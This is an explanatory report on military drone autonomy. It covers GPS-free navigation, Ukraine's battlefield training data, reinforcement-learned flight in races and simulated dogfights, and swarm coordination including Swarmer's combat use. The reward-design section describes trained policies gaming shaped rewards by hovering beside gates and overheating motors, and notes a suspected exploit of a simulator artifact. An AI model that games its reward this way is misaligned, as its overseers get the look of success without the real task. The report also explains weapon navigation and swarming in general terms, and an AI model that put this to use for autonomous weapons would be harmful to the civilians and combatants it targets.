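A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from faint radio signals, which a jammer can drown out or imitate. Without them, a drone can still estimate its movement from accelerometers, which measure changes in speed. Software adds up the measurements once to get speed and again to get position, so a small constant error b grows with the square of the time t:

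position error = ½ × b × t²

An error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the estimate 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten.

A camera can slow this growth. Software picks out distinctive points in one image, such as the corner of a roof or a bend in a track, and finds them again in the next. If the camera points straight down and the drone flies level, then:

distance flown = height × shift in pixels / focal length in pixels

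A camera with a 90-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide has a focal length of 320 pixels. At a height of 100 metres, a shift of 32 pixels means that the drone has flown 10 metres. If the software assumes that height but the drone is at 110 metres, the drone has flown 11 metres, and every distance the software calculates will be about 9 percent too short. A heading error of one degree puts the drone 17 metres off to the side for every kilometre flown, or about 350 metres after 20 kilometres.

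Motion estimates of this kind only add to the last position, so removing an existing error requires another method, such as matching the ground to a stored map. The software compares the camera image with satellite pictures of the area where the drone might be, and resets the position when it finds a good match. If the estimate drifts by 2 percent of the distance flown, a recognisable landmark every 2 kilometres keeps the drift below about 40 metres, but over 20 kilometres of unbroken forest or snow it reaches 400 metres. The software then has to search a larger area, which probably contains more places that look alike, and a false match can send the drone further off course than no match.

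According to Steckler, visual navigation works best on aircraft that fly high, because they can compare much of what they see with satellite images. A small FPV drone close to the ground has no equivalent reference. Poor visibility also causes problems, as do rapidly changing surroundings, such as a village that can look very different after a week of shelling. The best systems combine several kinds of sensor, which larger drones may be able to carry but the small, expendable drones most common in Ukraine cannot.

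*Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) lists navigation without GPS, by day and night, among the uses of AI at the front, but gives no figure for accuracy or range. The success rates that CSIS reported cover both navigation and the final approach to a marked target, so they do not show how well navigation works alone. The terrain images that investigators found after Russia's Zaporizhzhia attack are consistent with map matching, but do not prove that the drone used them to navigate.

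Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Britain's defence ministry has invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Ukrainian data, especially for technology that keeps working without satellite navigation or a reliable radio link.

### From combat video to an updated drone

Ukraine's main collection of training data began with footage from cameras along major roads. In 2022 a volunteer team called Avengers, which later joined the defence ministry, labelled the footage and trained models on it to recognise Russian vehicles. The footage and models lost much of their value when Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and stopped moving freely along roads elsewhere, a clear case of distribution shift. According to CSIS, the team turned to drone video, in which the angle, resolution and size of objects varied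 much more.

Most of the video now comes through DELTA, the military's battle management system, which combines reports and sensor data on a digital map. People use software to help them mark and name the objects in selected frames. Volunteers and companies did much of this work, so the Avengers team wrote common labelling rules, which also cover details such as season and image resolution. Developers then train a model on the labelled frames.

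The team checks the model on images kept out of the training data. For a particular tank, these show it in other colours and with camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets. A network can do well on its training images just because its weights were fitted to them, so only new images give a fair estimate of its errors. Engineers then copy the new weights to the drones, whose next flights supply more video.

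By August 2026 the collection held 5 million labelled frames, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. That would make only about 46 hours of continuous film at 30 frames a second, but the frames come from tens of thousands of missions, so their value lies in the variety of places, weather and cameras. Steckler cites a dataset of over 500,000 hours from Waymo, the driverless taxi company, recorded where its cars are meant to drive. Hours of driving and labelled frames are different measures, but no army has comparable coverage of the places where it may fight next.

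Combat video also has gaps. A drone that explodes on its target normally leaves only the video it transmitted, and jamming often cuts that off during the final approach, the part that developers of terminal guidance most need to see. Some units lower their video resolution to avoid detection. If both the software and the people watching miss a camouflaged vehicle, nobody labels it, and the next model may miss similar vehicles too.

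The best figure for how quickly software can be updated comes from Ukraine's network of acoustic sensors, which detects drones and missiles by their sound. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, and then upgrades all the stations remotely. This figure may not apply to attack drones, which could be in crates or scattered among many units when new software is ready. Military Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield AI data to allies in world-first move* (2026) describes datasets that Ukraine updates almost in real time, but labelling, training, checking and installation still take time. An update can also change a weapon's behaviour after its approval.

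### What Ukraine shares, and on what terms

Ukraine lets companies train their models on its data without handing the data over, through two main platforms. The Brave1 Dataroom, which opened in January 2026 and uses software from the American company Palantir, holds visual and thermal images of aerial targets. Its main purpose is to help interceptor drones find and destroy the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June. Avengers Labs, the platform built around the 5 million frames, also covers ground targets and infantry.

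A government resolution of March 2026 sets the terms for projects of the second kind. According to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary by the law firm Asters, the ministry reviews each application within 30 days and refuses companies with links to Russia. The contract must specify where and for how long a company may use the software, and how the ministry will monitor compliance. Ukrainian companies pay nothing for the right to use it. Nobody may extract or copy the underlying data, and exports of military products from the project need a permit.

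Foreign partners face similar limits. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) notes that Ukraine announced a data agreement with Germany in April, four months before the British one. Britain still describes itself as the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers Labs. British companies must work inside a secure system, where they see anonymised, delayed data to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The delay could matter for companies trying to recognise a new decoy, but Livingstone does not report how long it is. In return for access, Britain offers Ukraine research and engineering help. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026) promises safeguards on data and exports but creates no legal obligations.

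These terms protect the images more than they restrict what the trained models may do. The ministry lists terminal guidance among the most common uses of such models. In another use, an unmanned system enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If that logic includes attacking without a person's approval, the system is an autonomous weapon system.

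### Better algorithms, cheaper parts or more data

Civilian researchers made the biggest advance in image-recognition algorithms during the 2010s, before the full-scale war, by training neural networks on large image collections. They published much of their work, and Ukrainian developers still build on open-source vision software. But CSIS reports that in 2022 no commercial product could classify Russian equipment in drone footage. Developers lacked labelled footage, so the Avengers team had to create it. According to Steckler, the kind of detection model usually fitted to drones has since generally stopped improving on leading benchmarks. Recent gains in recognition therefore probably come more from data and better processors than from new algorithms.

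Navigation depends less on combat data. The geometry of motion estimation and the idea of matching the ground to a map are both old. Cheap cameras and processors brought them to drones that an army can afford to lose, though better matching software also helped. Terminal guidance gained from all three, but the $300 price comes mostly from small chips and mass production.

Some tasks will require more than cheap parts and additional images of tanks. Steckler thinks that telling a working vehicle from a wreck, or a fighter from a civilian, needs more sophisticated models that combine images with language-based reasoning, and these remain largely confined to simulations and demonstrations.

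### Why the United States has found this hard

The United States and its allies lead in advanced AI chips, and American defence spending reached about $1 trillion in 2026. The US military nevertheless has trouble fielding autonomous drones. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, identifies eight kinds of barrier: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. He would modernise some of these, particularly testing and oversight, rather than remove them.

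A lack of usable data is one weakness. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said that the service's data was scattered and unlabelled, and a Navy official said that warships kept only a tiny percentage of the data their sensors produced. An army at peace also doesn't get new combat video every day.

Dependence on Chinese parts is a harder problem. Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the American commercial market, and the United States depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. A drone also needs many simpler chips for flight control, radio and sensors, and China is on course to control the world market for those. American rules limit Chinese components in weapons, but many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. One manufacturer told CNN that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive".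 Ukraine and Russia also still use Chinese parts, although CSIS reported that China had banned sales of key components to Ukraine.

The Pentagon's Replicator programme shows how several barriers combine. It began in 2023, aiming to field thousands of expendable autonomous systems within two years, but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while many Ukrainian drones cost less than $1,000. Programme officials blamed slow contracts and a selection committee that may have lacked technical expertise. SpektreWorks, a small company, did much better with a simpler design. It won a contract in summer 2025 to build a low-cost attack drone based on the Iranian Shahed, and US forces were using the drone in combat less than a year later.

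Steckler expects that a major war would lower most of these barriers, as the war in Ukraine did, but would not immediately produce replacements for Chinese parts. He also doubts that pilots will soon disappear. Waymo's cars still need help from remote staff in difficult situations, even though they carry bulky sensors and drive on roads the company has checked, and a battlefield is less predictable than a street.

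He writes that all unmanned systems still need at least one human pilot, and often a whole crew. This fits most drones in Ukraine, but the drone in Zaporizhzhia was an exception if investigators are right that nobody piloted it after launch.

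## Flight and combat manoeuvres learned in simulation

Once a drone has an estimate of its position and a place to go, other software has to turn these into motor commands many times a second. Since 2020, programs trained to do this by reinforcement learning, mostly in simulation, have beaten expert pilots in simulated dogfights and real drone races. None of these contests required the program to work out whom to attack.

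### Learning to fly a course

One example is Swift, a racing quadcopter built by researchers in Zurich and at Intel. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a course of seven square gates that a drone had to pass in order three times.

The drone's *state* is its situation at one moment, including its position, speed and orientation. A real drone can only estimate its state from its sensors. Swift's estimate consists of 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's own movement and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate and 4 for its previous command. An *action* is the next command, which in Swift sets the total thrust and three rates of rotation. The *policy* is the rule that turns the estimate into an action. Swift's policy is a small neural network whose weights start out random, so the first simulated flights end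 in crashes.

After every action, the simulator returns a number called the *reward*. Swift earned reward for getting closer to the next gate, keeping that gate in the camera's view and flying smoothly, and lost 5 points for crashing. During training, a second network estimates how much reward normally follows from a given state. The training program adjusts the policy's weights to make an action more likely if it leads to more reward than estimated, and less likely if it leads to less. The team ran 100 simulated drones in parallel for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

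Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

- π is the policy, and J(π) is its overall score;
- t counts the steps of a flight, and rₜ is the reward at step t;
- Σ adds up the rewards over the whole flight;
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less;
- E is the expected value, the average over many flights that differ by chance, for example in their starting positions.

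The discount factor (γ) determines how far ahead a policy effectively plans. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe a simulated fighter that Lockheed Martin trained with γ = 0.99 and 50 actions a second. With these settings, a reward two seconds away counts for 37 percent of its full value (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one ten seconds away counts for less than 1 percent.

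### Rewards that teach the wrong thing

If a program is rewarded only for winning, a random policy may never win and so have nothing to learn from. In Lockheed's dogfight simulator, a program scored only when its aircraft's nose pointed almost exactly at an opponent at close range. Engineers therefore often add smaller rewards for behaviour they expect to lead to success, a practice called reward shaping. According to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), such rewards are prone to encouraging behaviour the designers did not intend.

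Suppose a designer gives a drone 10 points for each gate it passes and 1 point for every step it spends within a metre of a gate. In a trial of 1,500 steps, a drone that flies three laps of a seven-gate course earns 210 points for passing gates and a few more for being near them. A drone that hovers beside the first gate earns about 1,500, so training would favour hovering. Swift's designers instead rewarded progress towards the next gate. With that reward, a drone gains nothing by hovering, and one that flies back and forth loses roughly as much moving away from the gate as it gains moving back.

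Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology report in *MonoRace* that an early policy overheated the motors on real hardware by switching them almost exclusively between minimum and maximum power. Training had not discouraged this because the simulator did not model motor temperature and the reward did not penalise abrupt commands. The team then added a penalty for large changes in the motor commands.

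### From simulated air to real air

A simulator only approximates drag, battery voltage and sensor errors, and a policy can come to depend on the simulator's exact values. For example, a drone racing policy trained with simulated motors that each produce 10 newtons of thrust at full power might learn to brake for a turn at the last possible moment. If the real motors produce 9 newtons, the drone can't slow down in time and hits the gate.

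One remedy is domain randomisation, which changes the simulator's values at the start of every trial. A motor might produce 8 newtons in one trial and 12 in the next, so the E in the formula also averages over these different drones. A policy can score well across all of them only if it flies with some margin for error. The Delft team estimated its drone's properties from fast real flights, then trained most of its policies with most of those properties varied by 40 or 50 percent either way.

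That margin reduces speed. Delft's most reliable policy took about 23 seconds to complete a course and succeeded in 88 percent of 43 real flights, while a policy that took about 17 seconds succeeded in five of seven. The simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates less well, because it did not accurately reproduce errors in the camera-based position estimates.

Swift's designers corrected the simulator instead. They flew the drone around the real course for about 50 seconds while an external camera system recorded its true position. They then modelled the differences between simulation and reality, added them to the simulator and continued training. In simulated tests with more realistic aerodynamics or noisier sensing, three rival methods, one of which used domain randomisation, could not complete a single lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely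 fair, since only Swift had learned from real flights. The result may not conflict with Delft's success, because Delft also had flight data, which it used to choose the values it randomised around.

Both teams could therefore measure the drone they were going to race and fly it on the course beforehand. An army can also measure its own drone, but it cannot measure in advance the weather, damage and jamming the drone will face.

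Pope and colleagues found that identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics processors. At 50 actions a second, these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. The team solved the problem by cutting off the later decimal places.

### Dogfights in a simulator and in the air

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether software could learn close-range air combat. Eight teams entered, and the finals took place in August 2020. Each fight involved two simulated F-16s that could use only guns, and the simulator did not model individual bullets. A fighter inflicted damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance d between 500 and 3,000 feet:

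damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

Damage accumulated fastest at a range of 500 feet and fell to nothing at 3,000 feet. The only other way to lose was to drop below an altitude of 1,000 feet.

Lockheed's entry combined three policies. One manoeuvred to get behind the opponent. The other two attacked from any direction, and one of these took more risks to do more damage. A separate network chose among the three ten times a second. The program trained against scripted opponents and earlier versions of itself. It finished second.

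The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. According to DeMay and colleagues, whose laboratory built the simulator and ran the event, the program relied on very accurate shots as the two aircraft met. The pilot survived those early passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring aggressively, but still lost. Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.

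The programs had a large advantage over any real fighter because the simulator gave them their opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health. The human pilot wore a virtual reality headset designed to show similar information, but DeMay and colleagues still call this perfect knowledge unrealistic. An observer quoted in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) thought the winner might have exploited "some weird digital artifact" of the simulator. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the program had not been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

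DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. That September, software flew it against an F-16 with a human pilot. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

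Safety pilots aboard the X-62A were on the loop because they could switch the software off, though they never had to during the dogfights. If the aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered the remaining 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, leaving the pilots little time to intervene.

*US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that officials declined to say how often the X-62A won and described the purpose as showing that they could test such software safely. The flights support that claim for an aircraft with safety pilots aboard, but they don't show that the software fights better than a person. Kohler also does not explain how the X-62A located the other F-16, so the account doesn't indicate how well the software would cope with only its own sensors.

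DARPA (2023) reported that the first live flights differed in some ways from the simulations, as it had expected. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the version that fought in September differed from the one first flown. The demonstrations continued in 2024, according to DARPA's programme summary, *ACE*. FlightGlobal reported that in May the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A as it reacted to a simulated threat, again with a safety pilot aboard. The tests should inform work on the uncrewed jets that the Air Force plans to fly alongside its fighters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

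### Races against champions

Drone races test how well learned flight works with imperfect information. In 2022 the autonomous drone Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the course, and won 15 of 25 races. Swift had a map of the gates but had to estimate its own position from its camera and motion sensors. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots average 220, though the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images a second.

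Swift lost ten races, four after colliding with its opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was far ahead or behind. It had not learned to recover from a crash, and a change in lighting could make its vision fail.

The Abu Dhabi race of April 2025 was harder for the machines. The organisers supplied the drones, allowed one camera and a set of motion sensors, and banned external positioning systems. The course had 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, and competitors flew it twice. Delft's drone reached about 100 km/h and beat three world-champion pilots in a knockout tournament. It finished its first two races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14. The published results list no time for either competitor in the final.

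Autonomous drones can beat champions, but don't do so reliably. Most of the Delft team's rivals never came close to matching it. Two other autonomous drones lost to human pilots in the quarter-finals without recording a time. Another entrant, described in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), reached only 43 km/h in the time trial that Delft won. In separate tests, *On Your Own* (October 2025) recorded 5.04 seconds for a human pilot and 5.60 for an autonomous drone.

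Delft's drone completed the course on one flight even though a faulty camera cable corrupted half the images. But its vision software depended on the gates' rectangular shape and could not detect other drones. In a race between four autonomous drones, it flew into another team's drone and finished third.

The drones lost points for hitting gates or the ground, or for leaving the permitted area. Neither team's reward included anything about people, so people's safety depended on staying off the course.

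### Why a winner may still be unable to choose a target

The designers of a simulated duel decide in advance whom the program will attack. The AlphaDogfight simulator gave each program data on its own aircraft and one other, which was always the enemy. The data could not include an airliner or a friendly jet, so the program had to manoeuvre and aim but did not have to search for, identify or select a target. In a race, the aircraft has no target and flies through gates in a known order.

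A designer could add airliners to the simulator and deduct 100 points for hitting one. The policy would then learn to avoid whatever the simulator labels an airliner. No such label exists in the real world, so the weapon would have to identify airliners from its sensor data, and machine vision makes errors. It would have the same problem recognising a person who is trying to surrender.

A reward also needs numbers for things people disagree about. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose a designer awards 50 points for destroying a rocket launcher and deducts 10 for each civilian killed. A policy that maximises expected reward would attack if it expected four civilian deaths and hold back if it expected six. Even a million trials in which it applied this rule perfectly would provide no evidence that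 50 and 10 were the right numbers.

Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that each lesson from the X-62A applies to "every task you could give to an autonomous system". This is plausible for lessons about how to install learned software in an aircraft, monitor it and switch it off, but skill in a dogfight may not carry over to choosing targets. Pope and colleagues treat dogfighting as a basic skill that a pilot must master before harder missions, such as escorting other aircraft or attacking air defences.

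Learned flight could still make weapons more effective at the "engage" function. Bahnam and colleagues hope their work will mainly have civilian uses, but acknowledge that such fast flight has obvious military uses, both offensive and defensive. Their control network has only three layers of 64 units and runs 500 times a second on the drone's ordinary flight controller. A network that small could steer a cheap drone onto a target selected by either a pilot or a program.

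## How drones act as a swarm, and what swarms have done

Drones that work as a group have to take account of each other, unlike Delft's racing drone, which could not detect other drones. A swarm is a group of machines that share information and adjust to one another without a person controlling each one separately. Ukrainian forces have used small swarms, usually of three drones, in combat since about 2024, and an American test in 2016 involved 103. Most of the mass attacks that news reports call swarms are simpler.

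### Salvos, shared operators and swarms

In June 2025 Iran launched more than 100 drones at Israel, including Shahed-136s. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains that crews load a Shahed's route before launch, and that the drone generally cannot send information back or receive a new course. This is a salvo, in which many weapons fly preset routes at the same time. Russia uses the same method on a much larger scale. It launched at least 57,549 long-range drones at Ukraine between January and October 2026, according to the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*. Decoys without warheads fly among the armed drones, and defenders have to use time and ammunition on them too.

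*Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis by the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi, reports no public evidence that Shaheds divide up targets among themselves or reorganise an attack after losses. Some of the Russian decoys may relay radio messages, which a swarm would need, but a relay alone does not make the drones a swarm. Drones can also follow a synchronised plan without communicating. This may look like a swarm from the ground, but planners did all the coordinating before launch.

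In another arrangement, one person directs several drones through software that does most of the flying. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls this "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation and says the term best describes current technology.

Salvos, operator-directed groups and swarms respond differently when defenders shoot down a drone. In a salvo, the other drones continue on their routes and none takes over the lost drone's target. If one operator directs the group, that person can send another drone. In a swarm, software on the remaining drones detects the loss and redistributes the work. Many real systems fall between these types, for example when a person assigns the targets and the drones adjust only their timing and spacing.

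Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, shows how loosely people use the word "swarm". Trucks carried 117 quadcopters close to the bases, where operators piloted them by radio. If a link failed, software trained on images of bombers took over. Scientific American considers a group of drones more than a mass launch once they can identify targets without continuous steering. Militarnyi says this was not a swarm, because the drones did not act as a group, and attributes the result to 18 months of preparation. Militarnyi's use of the word is better, since a drone can recognise a bomber without exchanging information with other drones.

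A group of autonomous weapons is therefore a swarm only if the weapons coordinate with each other. The half-dozen Molniya drones that flew towards Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 transmitted no radio signals, so they were probably not coordinating, even if each one's software picked its own target. A swarm that carries only cameras, or whose targets are all selected by a person, is not an autonomous weapon system.

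### How three aircraft could share a search

Suppose three small aircraft have to search a wood for vehicles. They must stay apart, fly at the same height so that their images show the ground at the same scale, and divide the wood among themselves. Well-known methods can handle each task with short radio messages.

For spacing, most experimental swarms build on rules that the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds published in 1987 to animate flocks of birds. Each bird avoids collisions, matches the velocity of those nearby and stays close to them. An aircraft can apply the same rules several times a second, using the positions and velocities it receives from its neighbours:

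change in velocity = a × (push away from neighbours that are too close) + b × (neighbours' average velocity − own velocity) + c × (neighbours' average position − own position)

The designer chooses a, b and c to set the strength of each rule. No aircraft needs a plan of the whole formation, and none has to lead. The right strengths depend on the task. A high value of c keeps the group tight, which helps the aircraft cross open country together but is wasteful in a search, because three cameras then film the same trees. If c is too low, the aircraft may drift out of radio range.

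To agree on a height, the aircraft can repeatedly average their values with their neighbours'. Suppose that A would start at 100 metres, B at 130 and C at 190. A and B can exchange messages, and so can B and C, but A and C are too far apart. In each round, every aircraft updates its value:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + ε × Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

- xᵢ is the aircraft's own current value;
- xⱼ is the value it receives from a neighbour j;
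- Σ adds up the differences over all its neighbours;
- ε, the step size, sets how far it moves towards them, and is 1/3 here.

In the first round:

- A moves to 100 + (130 − 100)/3 = 110;
- B moves to 130 + ((100 − 130) + (190 − 130))/3 = 140;
- C moves to 190 + (130 − 190)/3 = 170.

The second round gives 120, 140 and 160, and the third gives about 127, 140 and 153. After ten rounds all three are within a metre of 140, the average of the starting heights. The average stays the same throughout because whenever one aircraft adjusts its value towards a neighbour's, the neighbour makes an equal and opposite adjustment. C's starting height affects A's result even though A never receives a message from C. The aircraft can complete all ten rounds by radio before any of them climbs or descends. If A and C had also been in range of each other, the group would have reached 140 in one round.

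Averaging doesn't help to divide the wood, because each aircraft needs a different answer. For this the aircraft can use bidding, in which each one estimates how many minutes it needs to reach each part of the wood and sends these estimates to the others as its bids:

| Aircraft | West | Centre | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 9 | 7 | 3 |

The simplest rule gives an area to the lowest bidder, removes that aircraft and area from the list, and repeats. A gets the west for 2 minutes and C gets the east for 3, which leaves B with the centre for 8, a total of 13 minutes of flying. If A had taken the centre and B the west, the total would have been 10 minutes, and the last aircraft would have started searching after 4 minutes instead of 8. This bidding is fast and needs few messages, but it can miss the best plan. More elaborate versions let aircraft exchange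 areas afterwards, which takes more messages.

Each aircraft keeps a list of the best bid it knows of for each area and passes the list on. When an aircraft receives a better bid for an area it has claimed, it gives up the claim. If the others stop receiving messages from A, they can put the west up for bidding again.

### Central and distributed control

One computer, on the ground or on a lead aircraft, could do all of this instead. With the nine numbers in the table, it could compare the six possible assignments and find the 10-minute plan. A person could also see the whole plan in one place and change it. Early experiments used central control because the drones had too little computing power. RUSI describes 2006 experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that each took weeks to plan and used a ground computer to feed data to a few drones. By 2015 researchers at the US Naval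 Postgraduate School could control 50 drones from one ground station.

Central control is vulnerable because the group depends on one computer and on every aircraft's link to it. Under distributed control, each aircraft runs its own copy of the program and acts on what it receives from the others, so losing any one aircraft need not stop the rest, but each works with partial and slightly outdated information. The two methods can be combined. For example, a ground computer may divide an area among the aircraft before launch and let them adjust the division in flight.

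Distributed control does not mean that every aircraft exchanges messages with every other. In a group of n aircraft, the number of possible pairs is:

pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2

If every aircraft in a swarm exchanges messages with every other, 10 aircraft need 45 links and 100 need 4,950. A group of 690, the design limit of one Ukrainian system, would need 237,705. The messages share a limited set of radio frequencies, where they interfere with each other or have to wait. If each aircraft instead exchanges messages with at most six neighbours, 100 aircraft need no more than 300 links. Aircraft in between relay messages to more distant ones, an arrangement called a mesh network.

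*Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) reports that drones running software from Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine, at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. RUSI notes that experts once dismissed launching many drones from uncrewed vehicles as too difficult because their signals would interfere with each other, but that better signal-management software has changed this.

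Information also spreads more slowly when each aircraft messages only its neighbours. If the aircraft form a chain and use the averaging rule, doubling the length of the chain roughly quadruples the number of rounds they need to agree.

Short radio links are harder to jam than long ones. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a signal from a neighbour 100 metres away arrives 2,500 times as strong as one from an equally powerful transmitter 5 kilometres away. A jammer that cuts off the operator may therefore leave the links between the drones intact, unless it is very powerful or close to them.

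### When links fail or information is wrong

If the link between B and C fails at the start, A and B settle on 115 metres and C stays at 190. The group has split into two parts, each consistent by itself. A one-way failure is harder to notice. If A still receives B's messages but B no longer receives A's, all three aircraft settle on 160 metres instead of 140. They agree, so nothing looks wrong, but A's starting height had no influence on the result.

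A broken link can also disrupt how the drones divide up the wood, because B and C may treat A as crashed and search the west a second time while A is still there. This wastes a few minutes in a search, but in an attack two drones could strike the same vehicle, perhaps after its crew had surrendered to someone nearby. An order to break off may likewise reach only some of the group.

False information can do more damage than missing information. If a fault makes C report 190 metres in every round, A and B will gradually move to 190. One faulty aircraft, or one that an enemy has captured and reprogrammed, can control the whole group's result. A common defence is for each aircraft to discard the highest and lowest values it receives before averaging. This only works if aircraft have enough neighbours, and in the example A and C have just one each.

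Scientific American describes another possible attack, in which a defender transmits false satellite navigation signals so that drones misjudge their positions or collide. If every drone misjudged its position by the same distance in the same direction, the group would keep its spacing but search the wrong place. Collisions would become likely if the errors differed from drone to drone.

Several drones can check one another's identification of a target, but they will often run copies of the same neural network, so they tend to repeat each other's mistakes, just as a single drone repeats its own from frame to frame. Suppose that each of three drones wrongly flags 1 percent of objects, and the group accepts a label only if at least two drones agree. The group would wrongly flag about 0.03 percent of objects if the drones' errors were independent, but its error rate could remain near 1 percent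 if they run the same network. Views from different angles reduce the problem somewhat.

If the drones ran different networks, their errors would be more independent, but the group would have to resolve more disagreements. RUSI's *Swarming Software's Defence Industrial Implications* raises this issue for allied forces, whose algorithms may interpret the same information differently. Requiring more drones to agree, like raising a single network's threshold, reduces false alarms but increases missed targets.

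A group can also go wrong when every aircraft follows its rule correctly and every message is true. If the designer sets the step size ε to 1 instead of 1/3, the three heights change as follows:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 130 | 190 |
| 1 | 130 | 160 | 130 |
| 2 | 160 | 100 | 160 |
| 3 | 100 | 220 | 100 |

Each aircraft moves too far towards its neighbours, and the gap doubles in every round after the first. The average remains 140. Engineers can prevent this fault by keeping ε below 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any aircraft has. But delayed messages can cause similar swings, and real swarms combine many such rules.

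Small differences in timing can change the outcome even when nothing is faulty. Suppose A's bid for the west arrives too late to count. B then gets the west, C the east and A the centre, which happens to be the better plan. The aircraft, their positions and their rules have not changed, but a short delay has sent two of the aircraft to different places. Ten messages can arrive in more than 3.6 million different orders. Designers may be able to show that a swarm will cover the whole wood without being able to predict which aircraft will be where, which makes a swarm's behaviour harder to test than a single drone's.

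### Swarms in combat

The best public evidence of swarms in combat concerns Swarmer's software. A Wall Street Journal report of September 2025, quoted at length in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, describes three drones that flew to a Russian position at night and determined among themselves when to strike. In a common operation, one drone does reconnaissance and maps a route, and two others follow with small bombs to drop on a trench. The software determines which of them releases its bombs and when.

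It bases this on each bomber's distance from the target, remaining battery power and munitions, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. These numbers could serve as bids, though the company may use another method. The bombers continue until the software recognises that the target has been destroyed, so the machine takes over part of the "assess" function. The bombers have no defences and cannot evade fire.

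Some of the reported sizes for these swarms come from actual use, and others from tests or design goals. A Ukrainian officer said that his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones, and that other units had used up to eight. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said the company had tested it with up to 25 and was preparing to test 100. The designers intended the software to manage up to 690, but that figure does not come from a flight. In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*, Kupriienko also said that Ukrainians had carried out more than 70,000 operations with Swarmer's software, but it is unclear from that total how many involved several drones working together.

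Swarmer's software reportedly reduces a crew from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. With the usual three drones, that is still one person per drone. Larger swarms would need fewer people per drone, but only if the same three people could manage eight or 25 drones.

Accounts of who selects the target differ slightly. According to the Wall Street Journal, an operator sets the area where the drones search for a Russian position, and also issues "the command to engage when it is spotted". The operator may give this command in advance, which would make the swarm an autonomous weapon system if software then picked out the position, or may wait for the detection before ordering the attack. Cherevko's summary has the same ambiguity. *Drone Swarms Go to War* states more specifically that the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video and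 can abort a mission. This would keep a person in the loop, but the article relies on the Journal's reporting and may have interpreted it.

The same article reports that the operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, to limit the enemy's chances of interfering. At an assumed speed of 36 km/h, a drone flies 600 metres in that time. An operator who sees a mistake may have to wait too long to correct it.

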